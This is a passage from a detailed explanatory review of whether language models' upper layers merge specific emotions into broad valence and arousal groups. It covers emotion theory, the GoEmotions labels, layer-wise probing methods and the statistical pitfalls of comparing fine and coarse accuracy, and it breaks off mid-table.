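# Do the upper layers of language models compress specific emotions into broad valence and arousal groups?

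## What are fine-grained emotions, valence and arousal, and what does the compression claim say?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. It turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through a series of layers that each revise them. Researchers can copy the vectors after any layer and test what information they contain about the text, including which emotion its writer expressed. These tests don't show whether the model feels anything.

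Under the late-layer compression hypothesis, specific emotions such as fear and nervousness become harder to tell apart in a model's upper layers, while broad groups (pleasant against unpleasant, agitated against calm) stay as distinct as they were. In partial support, Choi and Weber (2026) found in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* that pairs of emotions generally became easier to separate toward the middle layers of two models and slightly harder to separate in the final layers. Merging into broad groups is only one of many possible causes of that slight drop. Stating the hypothesis precisely requires a vocabulary for describing emotions, and psychology has two.

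### Categories and dimensions

The categorical view treats emotions as separate kinds. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, described anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise as distinct states that evolved to deal with fundamental life tasks. Ekman had once believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions, but abandoned that belief after finding evidence that some facial expressions are universal. In this account, each basic emotion is a family of related states. The anger family includes more than 60 facial expressions, all with the brows lowered and drawn together. Many everyday emotion words name variations within one family.

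Robert Plutchik proposed eight primary emotions instead of six. The review *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation* lists them as joy, fear, surprise, trust, sadness, anger, disgust and anticipation, and describes a wheel with the most intense forms at the centre. Macmillan's *A model of primary emotions* shows similar emotions next to each other on the wheel, opposites across from each other, and mixtures in the gaps between neighbours.

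The dimensional view replaces kinds with positions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is; arousal is how activated or calm it is. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories, and from their choices computed an angle for each word on a circle, with pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°. Excited came out at 48.6°, sad at 207.5° and calm at 316.2°, while afraid landed in the unpleasant, activated quarter. Those four words fill the four quadrants:

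| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | fear | excitement |
| Low arousal | sadness | calm |

The quadrants simplify the data. Sad, for example, lies less than 30° below the horizontal axis, so it is strongly unpleasant but only mildly low in arousal. Russell also found no sharp boundaries between the words, since different students put the same word into different categories.

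Russell and Ekman disagree about what counts as a broad group. Afraid and angry are close together on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and activated, but Ekman puts them in different families. A model that merged nervousness into fear but kept fear separate from anger would preserve Ekman's families, and so would keep more detail than the compression hypothesis predicts. Here, a coarse affect group means a grouping by valence, arousal or both, and a family is a level between specific emotions and coarse groups.

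Psychologists have not settled whether specific categories or valence and arousal describe people's emotions better. In Russell's data, two components accounted for 45.8% of the variance in 343 students' reports of how they felt, and three more raised the figure only to 58.9%. Posner, Russell and Peterson (2005), in *The circumplex model of affect*, argued that theories of basic emotions no longer adequately explain the findings of affective neuroscience. Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, collected reactions to 2,185 short videos and found 27 varieties of emotional experience, which category names captured better than valence and arousal did. But these varieties blended into one another, for example from anxiety through fear to horror. We should therefore expect any accurate description of emotions, in a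 model or elsewhere, to show some overlap between fear and nervousness.

Choi and Weber point out that psychologists now often replace the circle with a V, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal. Where this holds, a score for arousal may measure little more than the strength of valence. A cleaner test compares emotions on the same side of the valence scale, such as fear with sadness, or excitement with calm.

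### GoEmotions and its two coarse groupings

Much of the research on fine-grained emotion in language models relies on one dataset, *GoEmotions*. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 English comments from Reddit and had three or five people label each with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. In this literature, "fine-grained" usually refers to these 28 labels. Alon and Ko (2021), in a blog post about the dataset, report that the team considered 56 candidate emotions and dropped those that raters seldom chose, confused with similar ones or could hardly detect in text.

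Some of the emotion categories that were kept are still very close in meaning. The instructions define fear as being afraid or worried, and nervousness as apprehension, worry or anxiety. They define annoyance as mild anger and grief as intense sorrow. Raters agreed least about grief and nervousness, which limits how well any model could do on them.

Demszky and colleagues released two mappings from the fine labels to coarser ones. One follows Ekman's six families, with neutral as a seventh class, and the other has four sentiment classes. Wahltinez (2022) gives the full membership of the sentiment classes, and the two schemes fit together as follows:

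| Sentiment class | Family | Fine-grained labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Anger | anger, annoyance, disapproval |
| Negative | Disgust | disgust |
| Negative | Fear | fear, nervousness |
| Negative | Sadness | sadness, disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse |
| Positive | Joy | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
| Ambiguous | Surprise | confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise |
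| Neutral | Neutral | neutral |

The seven-class grouping differs from the four-class one only in dividing the negative emotions further. Both groupings put all twelve positive emotions in one class and all four ambiguous emotions in another.

Neither grouping sorts emotions by arousal. Both levels put excitement in the same class as relief, and the negative class includes both fear and sadness. The family level comes closer because it separates fear and anger from sadness, but it doesn't divide the positive emotions in a similar way. A study that uses only the released mappings can therefore test whether valence survives in the upper layers, but not whether arousal does. Researchers can take arousal scores from other sources, but those scores cover fewer labels. Choi and Weber used ANEW, a database of human ratings of English words, and found entries for only 17 of the 28 labels.

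The human ratings also have this coarse structure. When Demszky and colleagues clustered the emotions by how raters had used them, pairs that differ mainly in intensity, such as annoyance and anger, were placed close together, and the larger clusters closely matched the sentiment classes. Raters had picked the labels from a table that grouped them by sentiment, which may have contributed to this result.

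### What a layer does

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Every layer then updates the vector at each position in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions (in today's text generators, only from earlier ones), and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. In the usual design both steps add their result to what was already there:

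h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector for one token position after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a distinction that one layer writes into it stays there by default. It fades only if later layers cancel it or add so much else that it becomes hard to find.

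Models differ in their number of layers. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026), for example, covers seven models with 16 to 42 layers. Comparisons across models therefore use layer depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the whole stack, with the embeddings at 0 and the last layer at 1. Layer 24 is at depth 0.75 in a 32-layer model and 0.57 in a 42-layer model. "Upper layers" are those toward depth 1. There is no standard point where they begin, so a report of late compression has to state the depth at which the compression starts.

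### The claim in testable form

The standard instrument is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from hidden states while the model itself stays frozen. Decodability is how well the probe then predicts labels for texts it did not learn from. In these terms the compression claim has three parts:

1. The decodability of fine-grained labels peaks at some depth below 1 and falls from there to the last layer.
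2. Over the same stretch, the decodability of coarse affect groups does not fall. The full claim needs this for valence and for arousal.
3. The errors that appear late stay inside the coarse groups, so that a probe mistakes nervousness for fear and not for gratitude.

The first two parts concern change across layers, so a comparison at a single layer cannot test them. Coarse labels are easier for almost any classifier. When Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, on GoEmotions, it reached an average F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) of 0.46 on the 28 labels, 0.64 on the families and 0.69 on the sentiment classes. A similar gap at the last layer would not show that specific emotions had merged across the layers.

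An invented example shows what the third part adds. Suppose a probe at depth 0.7 sorts 100 comments and names the right emotion for 60, a wrong emotion from the right group for 25, and an emotion from the wrong group for 15. At the last layer only 50 are right, so fine accuracy is 50% however the errors are distributed. If the other counts are now 35 and 15, all ten additional errors are within the right group, and the result fits compression. If they are 31 and 19, both kinds of error have grown in about the same proportion, and the hidden states have simply become harder to read.

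Arousal overlaps with intensity, and annoyance and anger differ mostly in intensity. A model that kept a finely graded scale of arousal would therefore also keep part of the difference between them. The compression claim is consistent only if the upper layers reduce arousal to a division between high and low, with annoyance and anger in the same group.

### Three meanings of "compression"

Writers use the word for lost information, for coarse structure that dominates the geometry of the hidden states, and for a reduction in the number of dimensions. The testable claim above is closest to the sense of lost information, although a probe measures that only indirectly. The hidden states of a whole text at one layer are a fixed function of those at the layer below. Taken together they can keep or lose information about the emotion, but they cannot gain any:

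I(Y; H(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(ℓ))

Y stands for the emotion label, H(ℓ) for the hidden states at all positions after layer ℓ, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This rule does not apply to probe accuracy, which can rise when a layer puts existing information into a form the probe can use, or when attention moves information to the one position the probe reads. Accuracy can also fall while the information remains in another form or at another position.

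Coarse structure is dominant when the largest differences among hidden states are between broad groups of emotions. Iyer and colleagues clustered the hidden states for 36,308 GoEmotions comments without using the labels. In all seven models, the clearest division was into two groups, which largely separated positive from negative emotion. Iyer and colleagues call this "overcompression", but the hidden states still held information about the fine-grained labels. Probes on the same hidden states recovered the 28 labels with a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones) between 0.360 and 0.404, which is well short of perfect but substantial for so many categories.

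The two results are compatible because a probe can detect differences that clustering misses. If positive and negative texts lay ten units apart in the hidden states, and fear and nervousness lay a tenth of a unit apart with almost no scatter, a clustering algorithm would find only the positive and negative groups, while a probe could learn to separate fear from nervousness.

The number of dimensions is a third quantity. Iyer and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each label, which gives 28 points, and measured how evenly the variation among the points spreads over different directions. If direction i carries a share pᵢ of that variation, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). It equals 1 when one direction carries all the variation and 27, the maximum for 28 centred points, when 27 directions carry equal shares. The models' effective rank was roughly 8 to 12 at the layer where clusters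 best matched the fine labels, and it rose and fell across layers instead of shrinking steadily.

An effective rank of this size is possible even when one direction dominates. If valence carried half of the variation and ten other directions shared the rest equally, the effective rank would still be about 6. Choi and Weber found something similar with a related measure. In one of their models, Gemma-2-9B, the differences among 20 emotions spread over about 17 effective dimensions, although the two leading dimensions matched human ratings of valence and arousal in most layers.

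Emotions can remain distinct in a space with few dimensions. Russell's circle has only two, yet it places excited, delighted and happy at different angles. Distinctions can also be lost without a drop in the number of dimensions. If the hidden states of individual texts scattered more widely around the 28 averages, a probe would confuse neighbouring emotions more often, but the effective rank of the averages need not change.

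## How is a layer-by-layer accuracy curve measured?

Testing the compression claim takes a curve: a probe's score at every layer, plotted against layer depth. Researchers produce one in six steps:

1. Choose a set of texts, each with an emotion label.
2. Run every text through the language model without changing the model's weights.
3. After each layer, copy the hidden state at one token position, or average the hidden states over several positions.
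4. Train a separate probe for each layer on one part of the texts.
5. Score each probe on the texts it has not seen.
6. Plot the scores against layer depth.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, followed these steps with seven labels (Ekman's six emotions plus neutral). They assembled about 400,000 Reddit-style texts, had a language model label them, and held out 10% for testing. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, they probed layers 0, 9, 18, 27 and 36 (depths 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). At each layer, they took the hidden state of the last token and trained a small neural network to predict the label from it.

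At depth 0 the probe classified 14.3% of the test texts correctly, which is one in seven and no better than guessing. This is expected because Zhang and Zhong wrapped each text in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. Every input therefore ends with the same token, which has the same embedding each time. Any information about the text that a probe finds at this token at later depths must have arrived through attention.

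Five depths are too few for a study of late changes. If the highest of five scores is at depth 0.75, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A test of the compression claim needs to measure accuracy at every layer, at least in the upper half of the model.

A small change at the last point on the curve can come from the software used to extract the hidden states. Widely used software normalises the final hidden state, which rescales it, but returns the earlier ones without this step. Copying each layer's output directly avoids the problem. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of how moral and other distinctions develop during training, uses this method.

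### The probe

The standard probe is a multinomial logistic regression. It has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for every label k, and it turns a hidden state h into a probability for each label:

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

The sum runs over all the labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. The probe predicts the label with the highest probability. Training searches for the weights and constants that minimise

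−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

where N is the number of training texts, and hᵢ and yᵢ are the hidden state and the correct label of text i. The logarithm term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The λ term is the regularisation penalty, which discourages large weights.

The penalty matters because hidden states are long and some emotions are rare. In Llama-3.2-1B a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, so the probe has 2,048 weights to set for grief alone. Iyer and colleagues had only 39 comments labeled grief. They trained on 70% of their data, which included about 27 of these comments. Without a penalty, a probe could fit those 27 perfectly by relying on coincidences in their wording, then fail on new comments. Iyer and colleagues used another 15% of the data to choose λ and computed the score on the last 15%.

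Choosing λ separately for each layer is safest. If one layer's hidden states have twice the norm of another's, weights half as large give the same predictions and incur a quarter of the penalty. A fixed λ would therefore regularize some layers' probes more strongly than others, which could change the shape of the curve even if the information stayed the same.

A logistic probe can only draw flat boundaries between labels, while Zhang and Zhong's two-layer network can also learn curved ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models encode words and their grammatical forms, compares both kinds of probe across layers. If a distinction faded for the logistic probe but not for the network, the model would still encode it, but in a nonlinear form. Flexible probes also memorise labels more easily, so researchers check for memorisation with control tasks that use random labels.

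### Scores and their noise

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. It depends heavily on how common each label is. In Iyer and colleagues' data, 35% of the comments are neutral, so a probe that always predicted "neutral" would be 35% accurate.

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately. For one label, precision is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts with that label that the probe finds. F1 combines them:

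F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains six grief comments, and the probe labels five comments as grief, three of them correctly. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.55. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels. The probe that always predicts "neutral" gets an F1 of 0.52 on neutral and 0 on the other 27 labels, so its macro F1 is 0.02.

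Macro F1 is noisy because rare labels have few test comments. A 15% test set contains only about six of the 39 grief comments. If the probe in the example found one fewer of these, so that it labeled four comments as grief and got two right, F1 for grief would drop to 0.40 and macro F1 over 28 labels would drop by half a point. A small dip in macro F1 in the upper layers can therefore come from a handful of comments.

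AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen text with the label higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With many labels, researchers compute it for each label against all the others and average the results. AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's cut-off or on how common the label is.

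Single-number summaries of a curve can miss a drop in accuracy in the upper layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports, among other statistics, the first layer at which accuracy reaches 60% and the fraction of layers at or above 60%. Both would be the same for a curve that stayed at 95% to the end and for one that fell from 95% to 70% in the upper layers.

The location of the peak is also unreliable. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed Llama models for positive and negative sentiment in sentences from film reviews. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was highest at layer 3 (96.05%), but the same kind of probe reached 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one sentence out of the 1,821 in the test set.

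Picking the highest point on the curve also creates an apparent decline after it. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 69% at all 32 layers of a model, and researchers measure it on 2,000 texts. Each score then has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about two points above the true accuracy on average, and the flat curve would seem to peak and then fall. In practice, researchers score all layers on the same texts, so the errors are partly correlated and the apparent decline is smaller. They can remove this bias by choosing the peak layer on validation texts and measuring the drop on separate test texts.

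Error bars on the curve help if they cover the right source of error, which may be probe training or the choice of test texts. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals over several random seeds for probes that identify a text's language. Retraining the probes with new seeds shows how much accuracy varies between training runs, but not how much it would change with other test texts, unless the train-test split changes too. Resampling the test texts, with the same resample at every layer, gives an interval for the drop in accuracy between layers.

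### Where the hidden state is taken

The curve also depends on the readout position, meaning which of a layer's hidden states the probe receives. Iyer and colleagues compared several options on Llama-3.2-1B, using clusters instead of probes. They measured how well the clusters matched the emotion labels with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. These are the results at the best layer for the 28 labels:

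| Input and readout | Agreement with the 28 labels |
|---|---|
| Emotion prompt, final position | .171 |
| Emotion prompt, average over the comment | .045 |
| Emotion prompt, average over the whole prompt | .042 |
| Comment without the emotion prompt | .106 |

Averaging over the comment cut the agreement to about a quarter, probably because the prompt asks for an emotion and ends with "Emotion:", so the model must have the relevant information at the final position to predict the next word. An average over the comment also includes other information, such as topic and grammar, and clustering responds to the largest differences, whether or not they relate to emotion.

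Poorly matching clusters do not rule out decodable information, and with trained probes Di Palma and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They used texts with six labels (joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise), twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of reducing the hidden states to one vector. Besides the last token, these included the average over tokens, the maximum or minimum of each number over tokens, and a concatenation of all three. The best results were as follows, with layer 0 standing for the output of the first layer:

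| Model | Best accuracy with pooling | Layer | Best accuracy with the last token | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 1 and 10 (tie) | 68.3% | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2% | 1 | 69.4% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9% | 0 | 68.9% | 4 |

The choice of readout affected both the score and which layer scored best. In the 8B model, pooling worked best on the first layer's output. At that depth the hidden states are still close to the embeddings of individual words, so pooling them yields something like a list of the words in the text, and a single word such as "terrified" may be enough for a probe to identify the emotion. The last token's hidden state starts without this information and depends on attention to bring it in from earlier tokens.

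The same model can therefore produce a pooled curve that starts at its highest point and a last-token curve that starts low and climbs. The pooled curve would meet the first condition of the compression claim, a peak below depth 1 followed by a fall, even if nothing unusual happened in the upper layers. A study that finds a decline should report where it begins and whether it appears with more than one readout.

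The input format has a smaller but noticeable effect. Zhang and Zhong trained last-layer probes on seven chat models, once with the bare text as input and once with the full chat template. The template raised accuracy in every model, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. The late-layer changes that Choi and Weber described were slight, so a difference in template between two studies could hide such a change or look like one.

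The emotion prompt may also affect the curve, because it changes the model's task from predicting how a comment continues to naming an emotion. Fine distinctions between emotions could fade in the upper layers during one task and not the other.

### Why raw accuracies on fine and coarse labels are not comparable

Suppose a well-run study finds that accuracy at telling positive from negative emotions stays near 100% up to the last layer, while accuracy at telling fear from nervousness falls from 84% to 69%. Compression could produce this pattern, but an equal loss of both distinctions can produce nearly the same one.

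To see why, take two labels with equally many texts. Measure each hidden state along the direction that the probe uses, and suppose that the values for each label follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and that both bell curves have the same width. The sensitivity index, d′, is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ

The best cut-off lies halfway between the means, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The probe is right whenever a text falls on its own side of the cut-off, so

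accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, state the same relation in reverse: d′ is twice the z-score of the best possible accuracy.

Let the coarse pair have a d′ of 8 in a middle layer and the fine pair a d′ of 2. Now suppose that the scatter of individual texts doubles by the last layer while the means stay where they are. Every d′ is halved, whatever the labels. Compare this with a case in which only the fine pair loses half its d′:

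| | Coarse d′ | Coarse accuracy | Fine d′ | Fine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 8 | about 100% | 2 | 84.1% |
| Last layer, both halved | 4 | 97.7% | 1 | 69.1% |
| Last layer, only fine halved | 8 | about 100% | 1 | 69.1% |

Halving both separations lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for the coarse pair and 15 for the fine pair. This uniform loss looks selective because the coarse pair had far more separation than it needed for accurate classification. A loss that affects only the fine pair gives the same fine curve and a coarse curve that ends only 2.3 points higher. That difference is detectable on a clean test set of 1,000 texts, where the uniform loss produces about 23 coarse errors and the selective loss produces none. But both coarse curves look flat on a plot, and in real data, errors from ambiguous texts and wrong labels can hide a difference this small.

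AUROC has the same problem. Under the same assumptions it equals Φ(d′/√2), so halving both values of d′ lowers it from about 100% to 99.8% for the coarse pair, but from 92.1% to 76.0% for the fine pair.

Psychologists know this difficulty from experiments on memory and ageing. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in travel time. In one memory example, people who studied a list briefly seem to forget faster than people who studied it well, but both groups lose the same amount on a plausible scale of information in memory. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* extends the warning to categorical outcomes and to scales with a floor and a ceiling, both of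 which apply to probe accuracy.

Building on work by Geoff Loftus from 1978, Wagenmakers and colleagues distinguish differences that rescaling can remove from crossover differences, which it cannot. If coarse accuracy rose over the same layers in which fine accuracy fell, no stretching of the scale could make both show an equal loss. A flat coarse curve near 100% is weaker evidence, because a real loss can be too small to see there.

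This kind of saturation occurs in real models. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed a code-writing model at several stages of training for whether a word such as "for" was playing its grammatical role in a program. Median accuracy was 99.9% at both an intermediate stage and the final one, but between them the probe's margin, a continuous measure of how far apart it placed the two cases, fell from 16.5 to 14.8. AUROC had also saturated. Wilam compared training stages, not layers, but the accuracy of a coarse emotion probe near its ceiling would be equally insensitive to changes between layers.

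Accuracy can also fall as the number of labels grows, even when the distributions are no closer together. In an example from Das and Geisler, an ideal observer must find the one item drawn from one distribution when the rest are drawn from another. With the same two distributions throughout, the observer is right 74% of the time with two items, 64% with three and 58% with four.

Macro F1 can also rise when labels are grouped more coarsely, even if the probe ignores its input. A probe that always answers "neutral" scores 0.02 on the 28 GoEmotions labels, 0.07 on the seven families and 0.13 on the four sentiment classes.

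### Fairer comparisons

An unbounded measure such as d′ removes the ceiling, so researchers can compare the fraction of d′ that each distinction loses between the middle and last layers. In the example, the coarse distinction loses half when it falls from 8 to 4, as does the fine one when it falls from 2 to 1. The loss counts as selective only in the case where the coarse value stays at 8. d′ also stays the same if all the hidden states in a layer double in length, whereas raw distances double.

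Converting accuracy into d′ works only when accuracy is not close to 100%. With 1,000 test texts, one error corresponds to a d′ of about 6.2 and no errors to an infinite d′, so accuracy on such a test set cannot distinguish a d′ of 7 from a d′ of 8. It is better to compute d′ from the hidden states. The simplest way is to project the held-out texts onto the direction that a probe learned from the training texts, then divide the distance between the two labels' averages by their common standard deviation.

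Alternatively, the Mahalanobis distance uses all the dimensions at once and measures the gap between two averages in units of the scatter in each direction. A naive calculation greatly overstates this gap. Suppose two sets of 100 texts come from the same distribution in 2,048 dimensions, so their true d′ is 0. Chance differences in each dimension add up to an expected squared distance of 2,048 × (1/100 + 1/100), or about 41, which gives a d′ of about 6.4. The error grows as the number of texts falls, so rare labels would look more distinct than common ones.

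Cross-validation removes this bias. Researchers split the texts into halves A and B, compute the difference between the two label averages in each half (δ_A and δ_B), and combine them:

d² = δ_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ_B

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how individual texts scatter around their label's average. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel on average and two identical labels have a distance of about zero.

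Neuroscientists have also used cross-validated distances when classification accuracy was too close to its ceiling to vary. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* turned to them because a classifier could already tell from brain scans which finger a person was moving with close to 100% accuracy. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared measures in simulations and four brain-imaging datasets, and found continuous distances substantially more reliable than classification accuracy. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, Guggenmos et al. (2018) found that accuracy became more reliable when they weighted each prediction by the classifier's decision value, which is a simpler fix for a study that has already trained its probes.

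The formula for d′ assumes that both labels have equal variance. When they don't, a common version that averages the two variances can underestimate the best achievable discriminability by nearly 30% in one dimension, according to Das and Geisler. If only one label's variance changes with depth, that may account for part of a change in d′.

Fine and coarse probes should also train and test on the same number of texts per class. Otherwise the coarse probe has the advantage of more data. In the data of Iyer and colleagues, a probe that separates positive from negative can train on thousands of comments, while a probe that separates fear from nervousness has only 85 nervousness comments in total. Discarding coarse examples until the counts match removes this advantage. Zhang and Zhong balanced their seven classes by duplicating training texts from the rarer emotions and discarding test texts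 from the more common ones. Duplication keeps the probe from becoming biased toward common labels, but it adds no new examples of the rare ones.

Pairwise probes remove the difference in the number of labels, because each one chooses between two labels and guessing is always 50% accurate. The 28 GoEmotions labels form 378 pairs. In 127 pairs, both labels belong to the same sentiment class, like fear and nervousness, and in the other 251 they belong to different classes, like fear and gratitude. Researchers can compare the average d′ of these two sets at every layer. Pairs like fear and sadness, which are both negative but differ in arousal, extend the test to arousal. Iyer and colleagues trained one probe on all 28 labels, and note that this does not directly establish whether close pairs such as fear and nervousness remain separable.

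A 28-label probe can also give a coarse score without further training. Researchers replace each predicted label with its sentiment class and count how often the class is right. The fine and coarse scores then come from the same predictions, so the gap between them is the share of predictions with the wrong label but the right class. The third part of the compression claim concerns these errors.

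Iyer and colleagues applied this mapping to the models' written answers. Llama-3.1-8B's macro F1 was .351 when they asked it directly for one of the four sentiment classes, and .438 when they asked it for one of the 28 emotions and converted the answer. In five of the six larger models, the converted answers did at least as well as the direct ones. A model's score on coarse labels therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for them, and the scores of separately trained coarse probes may also depend on the method.

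Random guessing does better on mapped scores than on the emotions themselves, because a wrong emotion often belongs to the right sentiment class. If all 28 labels are equally common, it gets 3.6% of the emotions right and 36% of the classes. If a layer compressed the emotions completely, keeping the sentiment class perfectly and nothing else, a probe would get every class right but have to guess the emotion within it. The mapped coarse curve would then stay at 100% while the fine curve fell to 14.3%.

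## Does accuracy on specific emotions fall in the upper layers?

In most published experiments, accuracy at identifying specific emotions climbs steeply through the lower half of a language model and then changes little. Many curves end below their peak, usually by one to three percentage points. Chance could explain some of these drops but probably not all. None of the experiments shows that the additional errors are confusions between emotions in the same broad valence and arousal group.

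### Small falls after the middle layers

Zhang and Zhong probed two chat models for seven classes at five depths. These are the percentages of test texts that their probes classified correctly:

| Layer depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.25 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 0.5 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| 0.75 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| 1 | 78.8 | 76.7 |

Accuracy fell by 1.1 points from its peak to the last layer in Qwen3-4B and by 0.8 points in Llama-3.2-3B. The larger fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The balanced test set held roughly 3,000 texts per class, or 21,000 in all, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.3 points. Zhang and Zhong also trained last-layer probes for both models in a separate experiment, and those scores were less than 0.1 points from the ones in the table.

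A layer could score lower even if its hidden states hold just as much information about emotion. Every probe made a single pass over the training texts with the same learning rate, so a difference in the scale of the hidden states could be enough to lower the score. This is most likely in the last layer, since common software normalises only the final hidden state. Zhang and Zhong suggest another cause, that the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token.

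At the last layer, anger and disgust overlapped almost completely in all four models that Zhang and Zhong plotted. Joy was close to surprise and fear close to sadness, with neutral in the middle. This resembles compression, but the plots reduce the probe's seven output probabilities to two dimensions, which can hide differences that the probe still uses. In plots of Qwen3-4B at four depths, the clusters grew tighter up to layer 27 and looked nearly the same at layer 36, so the plots show no merging in the upper layers. The groups also differ from those the compression hypothesis predicts. Fear was grouped with sadness, although the two differ in arousal, and was separate from anger, although both are unpleasant and activated.

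The labels add some uncertainty because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, assigned all of them. It also rewrote or generated 77% of the fear texts. The probes therefore measure how well a model's hidden states match Qwen3-32B's fear labels, often on sentences that Qwen3-32B wrote.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained logistic probes for emotion on all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, choosing the regularisation penalty separately for each layer. The inputs were short descriptions of situations from the EmpatheticDialogues dataset, 400 for each of ten emotions. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each description. Cross-validated accuracy peaked at 65.6% at layer 11 (depth 0.39). It was close to that level from layer 8 to layer 17, then declined toward the final layers. The ratio of scatter between emotions to scatter within them peaked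 at layer 13.

Bollepally and colleagues plot the late decline but do not state its size. They checked the peak on 800 texts they had not used to choose the layer, and the layer-11 probe scored 63.6%. This is two points below the original peak, a difference close to the standard error of 1.7 points. A small drop is also expected because picking the best layer tends to inflate its original score.

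Their baselines show how much of the accuracy depends on individual words. A classifier given only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the averaged input embeddings reached 54.5%. The model's best layer improved on these baselines by about nine percentage points. Accuracy could therefore fall in the upper layers because the average there carries less information about individual words, even if similar emotions don't merge.

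Bollepally and colleagues also trained a probe for each of the 45 pairs of emotions. Guessing gives 50%:

| Pair | Hidden states | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| sad and hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| lonely and furious | 98.8% | 92.7% |

If the scores for each emotion follow bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity index d′ is about 0.5 for afraid versus terrified and 4.5 for lonely versus furious. The model barely separated emotions that differ mainly in intensity, so its upper layers had little left to compress. Devastated and sad would be a better pair to follow from layer to layer, because the hidden states separated them well, and clearly better than word counts did. However, Bollepally and colleagues report only one accuracy per pair, rather than one for each layer.

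### Experiments without a clear fall

Several other experiments found that accuracy rises to a high level and stays there. In the most detailed, reported in *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether emotion probes respond to emotional meaning or only to words such as "devastated". The experiment covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and used 80 texts with explicit emotion words, ten for each of eight emotions. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, also wrote 96 short scenes that convey the same emotions through events alone, and matched them with 96 neutral texts. One scene implies grief by describing a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Each prompt began with two solved examples and ended with "Answer:", and Keeman took the hidden state at the colon, where the model is about to name an emotion.

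On the texts with emotion words, the eight-way probes reached an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model and still scored that high in the final layers. The highest score came at depths from 0.52 in Gemma-2-9B's instruction-tuned version to 1 in Llama-3-8B's. These peak depths mean little because the scores had almost no room to vary.

Separating emotional scenes from neutral ones was easier still. Without any emotion words, AUROC for this task reached 1.000 at depths between 0.09 and 0.38. Keeman checked that the probe was not just responding to vivid writing by testing it on 24 detailed but unemotional stories, and it classified none of them as emotional. Naming the emotion was harder without emotion words, as the best eight-way scores show:

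| Model | With emotion words | Without | Cost (points) |
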